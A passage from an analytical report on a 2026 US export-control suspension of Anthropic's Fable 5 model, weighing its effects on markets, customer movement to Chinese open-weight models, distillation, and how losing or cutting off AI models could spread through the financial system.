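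This makes it more believable that part of Zhipu's rise came from the order, but the two cases are only loosely comparable. When a Chinese phone maker loses its American chip supplier, it must buy chips elsewhere, and investors can often tell who will sell them. Users of Fable 5 could stay with Anthropic by switching to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also did not sell its models in China, Zhipu's home market, so the order could only have brought Zhipu new customers abroad.

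The 2.5% figure does not apply to developers either. On average, Chinese firms made up only 9.4% of the affected suppliers' customers, and the controls usually stayed in force. The June order affected every customer, but only briefly and only for two new products.

### An unlisted developer and an order that might not last

Anthropic's own share price would have been the most important one on 15 June. Large listed companies owned part of Anthropic, but their share prices are a poor substitute. Suppose a company worth $2.5 trillion owned 10% of Anthropic, which was valued at $965 billion, and the order reduced that valuation by 5%. The company would lose $4.8 billion, or 0.2% of its own value, which is too small a change to detect on a day when the technology sector rose 3.4%.

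Prices also reflect how long investors expect a restriction to last. If lasting restrictions would cut a chipmaker's value by 20%, but investors see only a 10% chance of them, its shares should fall by 2%. A small reaction could therefore mean either that lasting restrictions would do little harm, or that they would do great harm but seemed unlikely. UBS doubted that the order would last. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank's warning about American technology firms applied only if the order was more than a "temporary blip", according to Axios.

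Studying more companies on the same day would not help. The Iran deal affected almost all of them, so the errors would not cancel out as they do across 250 events over a dozen years. Investors probably did not expect severe and lasting damage to American technology companies as a whole, since the market stayed calm. They may still have expected a loss of a percent or two, which for companies of this size would be hundreds of billions of dollars. If Commerce restricts a model whose developer has listed shares, the share price will show how much damage investors expect to the developer itself within minutes of the market next opening.

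## Whether restrictions move customers to rival and open-weight models

Investors who bought Zhipu's shares on 15 June may have been relying on the common prediction that denying customers an American model sends them to its competitors and makes those competitors stronger. The prediction holds only if users leave when they lose access and stay away once it returns, and if the extra business helps competitors improve faster. Each step needs its own evidence, because a developer can lose customers for three weeks and win them all back, and a competitor can gain customers without getting better at building models.

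Within days of the order, commentators predicted that it would move customers to rival and open-weight models. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) quotes Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, who expected the order to "push scale for Chinese open-source models". CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that European and Asian customers were looking for less erratic suppliers.

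Competitors advertised to those customers. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) lists three releases from the days after the order. Zhipu published GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it, Rio de Janeiro's city government released a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana AI promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say the timing was no coincidence. But a frontier model takes weeks or months to train, so the order could have affected little beyond the release dates and the advertising.

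### Where Fable 5's users went

The most direct evidence comes from programmers. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can label a proposed change to a project with the name of the model that helped write it. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used these labels on GitHub to follow 297 people who used Fable 5 in its first three days on sale.

| | Fable 5 on sale | Suspended | Restored (2–15 July) |
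|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-labelled changes that name Fable 5 | 82.3% | 0.9% | 26.9% |
| All proposed changes that have a Claude label | 16.5% | 6.7% | 8.1% |

During the suspension, 74.6% of the labelled changes named Opus 4.8, Anthropic's older model. That figure covers only work done with Claude, so it doesn't show how many people left for another developer. The second row of the table shows the share of programmers' work with a Claude label, which should have fallen below its usual level if many had left. It fell to 6.7%, the same as before Fable 5 came out. This test is rough because programmers often omit the label, and some may have used it more while trying a new model.

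These programmers also had little reason to leave. They proposed 5.0 changes a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before the release. The share of changes accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than without it (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). The programmers accepted nearly all of their own changes, so the acceptance rate reflects whether they considered the work finished rather than how good it was. But it suggests that the fallback model was good enough for their work.

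Most of the group's labelled work did not return to Fable 5 in the first two weeks of July. The 26.9% figure understates Fable 5's share, because a third of the labelled changes in July named no model, mostly because one programmer used a custom label. Without those changes, the share was about 41%. Anthropic also limited subscribers to using half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and it had just released another model, Sonnet 5. The share of work with a Claude label was slightly above its level before June, so most programmers who did not go back to Fable 5 had probably stayed with Anthropic.

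The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote on 12 July that OpenAI, another American developer, was winning users because of uncertainty about Anthropic's Fable 5. He was urging Anthropic to keep the model permanently in its subscriptions. By then the uncertainty was about Anthropic's commercial terms as well as the government's intentions.

### OpenRouter in June 2026

OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives programmers access to hundreds of models through one account and publishes how many tokens each model handles. Its customers can switch models easily, so a move away from Anthropic should appear there early. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal website, calculated each developer's weekly share of traffic in June. The third row below combines the shares of DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent, Xiaomi and Zhipu.

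| | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Five Chinese developers | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

Zhipu's share rose from about 2% to about 7%, counting its older model, GLM-5.1, which the post's figures omit. The combined share of the five Chinese developers did not rise, so most of Zhipu's new business probably came from DeepSeek and other Chinese competitors, whereas the post concludes that Zhipu took the share Anthropic lost.

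Anthropic's traffic on OpenRouter rose from about 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before Fable 5's launch (19.1% of the platform's 24 trillion) to 5.95 trillion in the launch week, then fell to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June. Anthropic's traffic was therefore higher near the end of the suspension than before the launch, although the platform's total traffic had grown faster.

The launch of GLM-5.2 seems to have increased traffic to Zhipu's models more than the order did. Traffic was below its usual level from 13 to 15 June, the first three days after the order, and quadrupled on 16 June, when GLM-5.2 arrived on OpenRouter. The order could still have contributed, since some customers may have wanted to leave and waited for a good alternative.

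### The longer rise of Chinese models

Graylin and Rosenwasser point to a much larger change on OpenRouter, where Chinese models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% among the top models in 2026. These figures are not directly comparable because the first is a share of all traffic and the second covers only the ten most popular models. The first figure matches *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens in which Chinese open models' weekly share was as low as 1.2%.

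The 61% figure also dates from February 2026, more than three months before the suspension. ITC.ua's *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка* (2026) reports that Chinese models handled 5.3 trillion (61%) of the 8.7 trillion tokens handled by the top ten models, in a week when the whole platform handled 12.1 trillion. Chinese models therefore had at least 44% of all traffic.

The next table repeats the calculation for later weeks. The September figures come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), the October figures from Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, and the November figures from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The shares in the last column are minimums because they exclude any Chinese models outside the top group.

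| Week | Leading Chinese models, trillion tokens | Share among top models | Share of all traffic, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late February 2026 | 5.3 | 61% | 44% |
| 7–13 September | 61.2 | 74% | 48% |
| 5–11 October | 86.7 | 82% | 50% |
| 16–22 November | 111.2 | 85% | 53% |

More than four-fifths of the rise since late 2024, as measured in the last column, had happened by February. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026) dates the start of the lasting Chinese lead over American models to about 19 March. Chinese open models had already overtaken American ones in total downloads by August 2025, according to Lambert and Brand's *The ATOM Report* (2026). These changes all came before the June order, so it cannot have caused them.

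American companies may have shifted further toward Chinese models after June. Chinese models had averaged 11% of these companies' OpenRouter tokens over the year to early February 2026. Their share then stayed above 30% every week and reached 46%, according to a CNBC report quoted in Human Progress' *Chinese AI models are gaining ground with US companies*. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* later reported an even higher share. The suspension may have contributed to that rise, but Moonshot also released its much-praised Kimi K3 in mid-July. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) says companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models before then.

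### Price

According to Gordon, a million output tokens cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5. An OpenRouter employee cited in The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* says Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than American ones. The startup Lindy moved all its work from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive says the switch saves millions. Customers like Lindy would have had the same price incentive to leave without any export control.

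A low price per token can overstate the saving on a whole job if the cheaper model uses more tokens. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used 16,000, or about 2.6 times as many. If GLM's tokens cost a sixth as much, the job would cost a bit under half as much. Customers also choose models for reasons other than price. DeepSeek raised prices for its latest flagship models in August, and its traffic was still growing in October, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

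Firms can use Chinese models without sending data to China. WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* reports that many startups use hosting companies that keep the data in the United States. This removes one obstacle for firms worried about confidentiality, but not for those that bar Chinese models altogether.

### How far OpenRouter represents the market

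OpenRouter's customers want to compare models and switch between them. Yicai Global points out that OpenRouter's figures leave out developers' own APIs and apps, the big clouds, and models that companies run themselves. OpenAI has never ranked first on OpenRouter, although it is one of the two largest sellers to businesses. The bank in earlier sections, which buys a single model through a cloud under a negotiated contract, would not appear in the data.

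Counting tokens also gives cheap models more weight than counting money would. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) notes that some developers' tokens cost 10 to 30 times as much as others'. If Chinese models handled 60% of tokens and American models handled 40% at ten times the price, the American developers would receive 87% of the money (400 ÷ 460).

Researchers also favour Chinese open-weight models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese models accounted for 60.5% of open-weight use in research papers that used only one family of models. Alibaba's Qwen alone made up about half, while OpenAI's open-weight model appeared in 0.7% of the papers. Researchers often need the weights so that they can modify a model, and closed American models do not allow this even when access is secure.

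### Anthropic's business after July

Anthropic's revenue figures include the customers that OpenRouter misses. Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). It rose by $6.9 billion in the second quarter, which included most of the suspension, and by $5.2 billion in the third.

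The slower growth is consistent with the claim that the suspension drove customers away, but equally consistent with the other explanations from Anthropic's prospectus and its critics. Anthropic's reported annualised revenue also kept growing, from $47 billion in May (*Anthropic IPO Preview*, 2026) to about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026).

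Large customers in particular stayed. By the end of September, more than 1,900 had spent at least $1 million over the previous year, nearly double the number in April, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026). These totals are too broad to rule out a modest loss. If the suspension cost Anthropic 3% of its third-quarter sales, about $500 million, the loss would not be visible in figures that grew 45%.

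Anthropic lists cheaper and open-source models as a risk in its prospectus, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). Customers who leave for cheaper models may be harder to win back than those who left because of the order, since restoring Fable 5 did not change its price.

A buyer who moves to a Chinese model to escape political risk may still face it, because China could restrict its firms' future models, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out.

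### Whether competitors improve faster

Extra customers can help a competitor by bringing in money for research and showing it how people use its models. Evidence from controls on goods supports the point about money. Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that Chinese suppliers expanded and earned higher profits when their American competitors lost customers because of US controls.

The developer of an open-weight model can gain users without gaining revenue. If the bank runs a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2, or rents it from an American hosting company, Zhipu may receive nothing. Yicai Global reports that Chinese developers have struggled to turn their lead in traffic into revenue, while foreign competitors remain strong in the work that customers pay most for. The June order probably helped Zhipu more by lifting its share price, which made it cheaper to raise money, than by bringing in payments from former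 Fable 5 users.

Restrictions can also push a country to develop its own technology. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of American chip controls may have sped up China's progress by forcing its developers to build cheaper and more self-sufficient systems. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also lists limited computing power among the reasons Chinese laboratories work so hard on efficiency.

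The gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during those years, but this does not show that the controls narrowed it. The gap might have closed faster if Chinese developers had been able to buy all the chips they wanted. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes the controls' weakness partly to poor enforcement and a growing grey market. If that is right, some of China's progress came from chips that the controls failed to stop, which supports enforcing the controls better as much as it supports dropping them.

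Chinese policy also played a part. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that when Washington approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying them to create demand for Chinese chips. AEI's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI* says that a Chinese model released in June, which may match Anthropic's Mythos in hacking, was reportedly trained on domestic chips. If both points are confirmed, they would suggest that China can now build a strong model without American hardware, but not that it can build or run as many as it wants.

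There is good evidence that limited computing power still holds Chinese developers back. As of October, their largest model had used only about a fifth of the 10²⁶ training operations that both countries chose as a threshold. The November chip rule could tighten this limit by cutting off access to American chips rented in other countries. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely.

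A delay like that would matter to anyone who relies on open-weight models as a fallback. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed model when Moonshot published its weights. The average lag would be about 155 days if Moonshot released a new model every six months, and nearly 250 days if it released one a year. These estimates assume that each new Moonshot model starts 64 days behind, no other open-weight developer overtakes Moonshot, and closed models keep improving steadily.

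Withdrawing an American model therefore helps Chinese competitors by increasing demand for their models, whereas withholding chips hurts them by making it harder to train better ones. Chris McGuire, a guest on the podcast described in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), complained in June that Canadians had lost access to American models while loopholes still let the chips behind them reach China.

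### Distillation

Cutting off access might also slow competitors down by making distillation harder. The developer of the weaker model, the student, writes a large number of questions, collects the answers of the stronger model, the teacher, and adjusts the student's weights until it would probably write the same answers itself. A common way to measure the student's error on one answer is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

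Here $x$ is the question, $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a student with weights $\theta$ assigns to the next token. A token adds 2.3 to the error if the student assigns it a probability of 10%, and 0.1 if the probability is 90%. Training adds up the error over all the answers and adjusts the weights to reduce the total.

The answers cost little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars spent on a leading teacher. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $100,000, plus a charge for the questions. The student's developer still needs chips and a capable model to start from. Copying answers alone is unlikely to make the student better than its teacher, but it can make catching up much cheaper.

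This gives developers a commercial reason to restrict access, since each sale to a competitor may help that competitor build a cheaper substitute. They also have a security reason, because a student model can learn to find and exploit software flaws from a teacher model's answers without acquiring the safeguards around the teacher. If the student's developer publishes its weights, nobody can monitor how people use them.

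How much Chinese developers have relied on distillation is disputed. Anthropic and OpenAI have accused DeepSeek and others of it. According to the Japanese website Timewell, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory in September 2026, and China's foreign ministry called the advisory a smear. Moonshot had denied the practice in July. eWeek reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the United States could sanction foreign models built on stolen American technology.

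If the accusations are true, they also show how hard it is to keep competitors out. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sells its models in China, so anyone collecting answers there must already be getting round a ban. The June order blocked competitors from Fable 5 by blocking everyone, but it lasted only 19 days, so a competitor could start collecting answers again on 1 July.

### Whether a temporary lead is worth the cost

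Graylin and Rosenwasser accept that a model as good at hacking as Mythos could help a hostile user attack banks and infrastructure if its safeguards failed. They still think denying foreigners access is a mistake. They argue that competitors catch up anyway and that foreign buyers learn from each cutoff that depending on American AI is a risk. The ban also affects the developers' staff, because up to 70% of the technical employees at leading American laboratories were born abroad. Graylin and Rosenwasser would keep American models open to the world and regulate them at home.

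The data from June support only part of this argument. Buyers had good reason to be warier of American suppliers, but neither Hua's programmers nor Anthropic's accounts show large numbers leaving, and the Chinese gains on OpenRouter began much too early to be a reaction to the order. A lasting or repeated restriction could have a much larger effect. Customers can wait three weeks for a model, especially if they have a good fallback, but a company planning for the next five years may not want to rely on a supplier whose models Washington might cut off again.

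Their alternative would also keep some models off the market. They write approvingly of pre-release testing, and when a government blocks an unsafe release, customers can't get the model. But such a rule would depend on what the model can do rather than the customer's nationality, so a foreign buyer would be no worse off than an American one.

Restrictions may be justified even if rival models soon catch up, because a few months may be enough for banks and software companies to repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. Suppose a restriction costs American developers $10 billion in lost sales and is meant to prevent an attack that would do $200 billion of damage. On these invented figures, the restriction is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of the attack by more than 5 percentage points. It would not lower the chance at all if attackers had an equally useful model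 from another supplier, and it might raise the risk if it also kept the model from the people repairing the flaws.

The June order had both weaknesses. According to Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7 and other models could produce the same results as the bypass that prompted the order, and defenders lost Mythos 5 for two weeks. Giving defenders a model first and selling it widely later would make better use of a temporary lead. Other customers would have to wait, but no one would lose a model they had already built into their work.

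## How a cutoff or failure could spread through the financial system

Banks, insurers and payment companies owe one another money every day, so trouble at one of them can soon reach the rest. The loss or failure of an AI model could spread through four channels:

- **Operational:** many institutions lose the same service at once, and payments, claims or compliance checks queue up.
- **Cyber:** institutions without the strongest models repair security flaws later than attackers find them.
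- **Behavioural:** institutions using the same model make the same mistakes or the same trades.
- **Financial:** a restriction lowers the revenue investors expect from AI, which hurts share prices and the debt that pays for data centres.

Parts of each channel have already happened, but no AI cutoff is known to have caused harm across the whole financial system.

### Queues of payments and claims

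Suppose the European bank from earlier sections uses a model to check payments that its software flags as possible fraud. The model normally clears 2,000 a day, and staff could clear 500 by hand. If the model goes down, the bank must either hold the other 1,500 payments or release them unchecked. At an average of €20,000 per payment, holding them would keep €30 million from arriving that day, and some recipients needed the money to pay someone else.

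Delays are more dangerous when financial firms are waiting for one another. Liz Oakes, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has described how an outage can leave a firm short of cash. A firm that cannot send collateral, the assets that secure a debt, may miss a margin call, a demand for more collateral after prices move. Customers and investors may then lose confidence and withdraw money, leaving the firm less able to withstand another shock.

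Many firms could face a cutoff or failure at once if they share a supplier. UK Finance, the British banking trade body, notes that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt them, just as an attack could. A legal order against a model would have the same immediate effect.

The closest large example is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which did not involve a language model. A faulty update from the security company disabled millions of Windows computers, and staff had to repair each one by hand. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU financial system as a whole, cites estimates that the outage cost the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, more than $5 billion (*Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective*, 2026).

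Losing a model would do less damage than the CrowdStrike outage in one respect, because the bank's computers and records would still work. But CrowdStrike's customers could repair their own machines, whereas a bank cannot restore a model that its developer has withdrawn.

AI outages have mostly lasted hours, so a queue long enough to endanger other banks is still hypothetical. But ordinary cloud failures already worry officials. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Milliken and Seers) reports that, after recent outages at Microsoft and Google, the Bank warned financial institutions against relying on a single provider of critical software.

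### Security flaws that banks repair too late

The ESRB's July 2026 note treats access to frontier models mainly as a matter of defence against hackers. It describes how Anthropic and OpenAI first offered the models that are best at finding software flaws mostly to American institutions, then to those in a few other jurisdictions outside the EU, and later to those in some EU countries. The June export-control order then ended European institutions' access to Anthropic's latest models.

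The ESRB concludes that early access to future models "cannot be assumed" and that unequal access among EU institutions could become permanent. It also warns that other governments could use access as political leverage. Its note still describes Anthropic's early-access programme as halted, although Commerce had lifted the controls on 30 June. That error does not affect the main argument, because Commerce could impose similar controls again.

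Access matters because defenders have less time than they used to. When researchers find a serious flaw, they usually tell the software's maker privately and allow it up to 90 days to write a patch. Once the flaw was published, attackers used to need more time to turn it into a working attack. The ESRB reports that current models can shorten this whole process to less than a day.

A patch can help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of the software to see what changed. A bank that installs the patch immediately risks breaking its own systems, but testing it first leaves the bank open to attack in the meantime. Small banks have the hardest choice, because security tools and specialist staff cost them more relative to their size.

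A European bank would still benefit somewhat from models it could not use. If Microsoft uses a restricted model to find a flaw in Windows, the bank receives the patch along with everyone else. But nobody outside the bank is likely to check the payment software the bank wrote for itself.

Suppose a bank's software contains 600 flaws that a frontier model can find, and the bank can repair ten each working day, so repairing them all takes 12 weeks. If attackers get an equally capable open-weight model after six months, a bank with access from the start will have finished by then, but a bank that gets access only four weeks before the attackers will have repaired 200 flaws and still have 400 left.

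There is good evidence that the models help defenders find flaws. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* for July 2026 states that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had identified 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software by 22 May. Anthropic had reported 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its usual number. Checking and repairing flaws may therefore limit defenders more than finding them does.

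Most evidence about attackers comes from tests. The ESRB cites a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of the steps on average, while the best models of spring 2026 could complete them all. The Bank of England noted in July that nobody defended the simulated networks. By November it judged that better AI agents and open-weight models were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability.

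The ESRB illustrates the danger with three invented scenarios and does not estimate how likely they are:

| Attackers and targets | What happens |
|---|---|
| Criminals attack small banks, investment firms and crypto companies | Several crypto companies suffer catastrophic damage, authorities step in to wind up or restructure one bank, and customers move their deposits to larger banks |
| Foreign intelligence services spy on large banks and authorities | Services keep running, but confidential information leaks for years and European banks lose business |
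| A state attacks payment and settlement systems while spreading false information | Backup arrangements fail, criminals join in with a leaked copy of the model, and the whole financial sector suffers severe damage |

In all three, European institutions or authorities lack authorised access to comparable models. Losing access makes the attacks harder to detect and stop, though it does not start any of them. A cutoff could therefore harm even a bank that does none of its everyday work with the model.

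The ESRB expects defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run. It worries about the years before then, when a visible lack of defences could also lead investors to charge EU institutions more to borrow. AI-driven attacks on many banks at once remain hypothetical.

### The same mistakes and the same trades

A shared model can do harm without going offline, as in the earlier example of insurers that all set aside too little for claims. The Bank of England warned in 2025 that many lenders could likewise misjudge the same risks, and that some households and businesses could lose access to services as a result.

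Suppose ten lenders each wrongly reject 5% of sound small businesses. If their mistakes are unrelated, a rejected business can almost certainly borrow from one of the others. But if all ten use the same model and it makes the same mistakes for each, 5% of sound businesses cannot borrow from any of them. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so a regulator checking one lender at a time would not notice the difference.

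Trading could go wrong in a similar way if one model advises many funds, because they may buy the same shares and then try to sell them at the same moment. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) call this model uniformity in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the ESRB's scientific advisers. They note that people already learn the same financial theory from the same textbooks and that a few companies supply much of the industry's risk software, so AI could make existing herding worse.

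The best historical evidence comes from flash crashes, in which computerised trading makes prices fall and recover very quickly. On 6 May 2010, one hit contracts based on the main American share index. Such crashes have so far affected few institutions, but Cecchetti and colleagues worry that AI could bring the same speed to other parts of the financial system. Some economists expect AI to make markets more stable, because it might process news more accurately than people do. Cecchetti and colleagues reply that this argument assumes perfect markets.

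Autonomous trading models did not yet seem to be widely used when the Bank of England looked at the question in 2025. Trading fell during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that many small investors use the same tool, but not that their use of it causes a market crash.

A cutoff could concentrate model use by moving many users to the same fallback. In the earlier example of ten software vendors, three AI models had shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. If the largest disappears and its users divide between the other two in proportion to their shares, those shares become 75% and 25%, and the Herfindahl index of market concentration rises from 4,600 to 6,250. An error in the leading fallback model would then affect three-quarters of the banks that use these products.

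### AI revenue, share prices and debt

Technology companies borrow heavily to build the data centres that run AI models. The largest, known as hyperscalers, are on course to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that this is more than double last year's amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* puts hyperscalers' combined debt and off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion.

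In off-balance-sheet commitments, a separate company often borrows money to build a data centre, and a hyperscaler promises to rent the building or guarantees part of the debt. The loan does not appear among the hyperscaler's own debts, and the lender depends on a promise whose value is hard for others to judge.

The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a cloud company invests in a model developer that spends the money on the company's cloud service. If the developer loses its customers, the cloud company can lose the value of its investment and one of its largest buyers.

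A data centre that cannot support newer chips can also lose value before its owner repays the debt on it. In July, the Bank of England found that most debt for AI investment ran for more than ten years and had paid for buildings rather than the chips inside them.

A restriction could reduce what investors expect developers to earn. Developers would then have trouble paying for computing, hyperscalers would earn less from their data centres, and lenders would charge more for new loans. Financial trouble could also cause a loss of access, because a developer that could no longer borrow or pay its cloud bills might have to withdraw a model that banks were using.

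The Bank of England has estimated the effects of a severe loss of confidence in AI. In its scenario, American share prices fall 45% over six quarters, and the extra interest that companies pay compared with safe borrowers rises by 3.5 percentage points. A company refinancing £100 million would pay £3.5 million more each year. UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points, about half of it because of higher borrowing costs for companies and about 36% because of lower share prices.

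UK banks had already withstood stress tests severe enough to cover these effects on the economy. But the scenario assumes that government bond markets keep working well, and the damage could be greater if they did not. It also begins with investors deciding that AI will be less productive and profitable, not with a cutoff. A short restriction on one developer would probably have a much smaller effect.

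Customers who switch to a competitor still need computing, and hyperscalers may rent the same chips to that competitor. Data-centre debt is therefore more vulnerable to a restriction that reduces overall AI use than to one that moves customers from Anthropic to OpenAI.

AI shares fell in autumn 2026 for other reasons. Major share indices lost about 4–6% over three months as investors worried about AI companies' prospects, according to a shorter version of the Reuters story. In one week in November, companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in value before a partial recovery, World Journal reports. Some hedge funds made the price swings larger by reducing their borrowing, but the damage to other markets was limited.

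Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that some private credit funds, which lend outside the public bond market, are already choosing AI projects more carefully. The Bank of England warns that trouble at one company can make borrowing harder for similar projects.

The November chip rule could hurt lenders even if European banks kept access to every model they use. Suppose the Norwegian data centre from an earlier example collects $20 million a year after running costs, including $8 million from its Chinese customer, and owes its lenders $14 million a year. If it cannot get a licence and loses that customer, it will have $12 million, which is $2 million less than it owes each year. It could recover quickly by finding another tenant, since chips were scarce in mid-2026.

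Lenders to unfinished projects could be in a worse position. The rule also limits shipments of advanced chips into five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil. A company could finish a data centre in one of them but be unable to get the chips to fill it, leaving the lender with a claim on an empty building. It is still unclear how much debt depends on affected customers or sites.

### What worries officials most

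Financial authorities have written far more about cyberattacks and high share prices than about an AI model failing or being cut off. In August 2026, Andrew Bailey, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. FSB (2026), the board's announcement of the letter, calls the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk "the most immediate concern". Bailey also warned in the letter that heavy borrowing by investors, high prices and optimism about AI could deepen a market fall.

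| Source | Main concerns about AI | Closest concern to losing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Cecchetti and colleagues, December 2025 | Systems that are hard to monitor, few suppliers, similar models | High cost of changing suppliers, or a court ruling that disables one |
| ESRB, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | European institutions may lack access to the best models for defence |
| Bank of England, July 2026 | Share prices, debt and cyberattacks | Trouble at shared technology suppliers |
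| FSB, August 2026 | Cyberattacks, then borrowing and share prices | Resilience of critical suppliers |
| Bank of England, November 2026 | AI borrowing, cyber and operational risks | Dependence on common technologies and providers |

The agreement between the last three rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bailey is also the governor of the Bank of England.

Cecchetti and colleagues come closest to a general theory. They list five sources of systemic risk: assets that owners cannot sell quickly enough to repay what they owe, shared investments, connections between firms, services without substitutes, and borrowing that makes booms and busts larger. They match these with 11 existing features of AI. The difficulty of monitoring AI systems worsens all five, while the small number of suppliers and the similarity of models each worsen four. They accept that a feature linked to two risks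 could do more harm than one linked to four, so the counts do not measure danger.

Officials have good reasons to rank cyberattacks above the loss of a model. An attacker can choose the worst moment, corrupt records and attack repeatedly, whereas a cutoff leaves a bank's data intact and usually leaves other models available. But model loss may rank low partly because authorities have no record of which essential tasks depend on which models. The ESRB points out that some financial firms do not have to keep the EU's register of technology contracts.

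The Bank of England's tests have similar priorities. In October 2026, an industry group simulated the failure of a global cloud provider, and the Bank's 2027 stress test will include a frontier-AI scenario, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The plans describe cyber incidents and the disruption that follows them, but do not mention a government order to withdraw a model.

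### Two models of contagion

*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulates an attack on a company that supplies AI to banks. The simulation has 60 invented suppliers and 220 invented banks. The average bank uses about 11 suppliers, and the best-connected supplier serves 194 banks.

The attack can spread each day from one supplier to any other that serves the same bank. Banks that use an affected supplier gradually work less well. Once a bank is working badly enough, banks that have lent to it take losses. A bank fails if these losses exceed a set share of its capital.

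The number of other suppliers that one affected supplier would infect, if none had yet been hit, is

$$R_0 = \frac{\alpha k}{\gamma}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the daily chance of passing the problem to a connected supplier, $k$ is the average number of connected suppliers, and $\gamma$ is the daily chance of repair. Leytes sets these at 0.10, about 41 and 0.18, so $R_0$ is about 22.8. A problem can spread when $R_0$ is above 1, so a value this high makes a large outbreak very likely.

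| Importance of the first supplier hit | Banks impaired at the peak | Banks that fail | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 128 | 8.1 | $1,612 billion |
| Middle | 71 | 1.4 | $194 billion |
| Low | 12 | 0 | Almost nothing |

Attacking two of the most important suppliers raises the average loss to about $3 trillion, while attacking ten unimportant ones at once impairs only about 27 banks and causes almost no loss. Customer concentration therefore matters much more in this simulation than the number of suppliers attacked. Doubling the repair time after an attack on one important supplier also raises the average loss, to $2.342 trillion.

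These losses depend heavily on the assumption that trouble spreads between suppliers. At the peak of the worst single-supplier case, the attack has reached 43 of the 60. A legal order against Claude would not disable GPT or Gemini in this way, but it could disable many software products built on Claude at once, which is a more realistic way for several suppliers to fail together. Leytes treats a supplier that goes offline the same as one that gives corrupted answers, so the simulation cannot distinguish a cutoff from a hidden attack.

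*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) takes a more mathematical approach. It studies large numbers of AI agents that share one model and can take actions, such as sending a payment. Nagaraj and Lee both work for the US Federal Reserve, but the views in the paper are their own.

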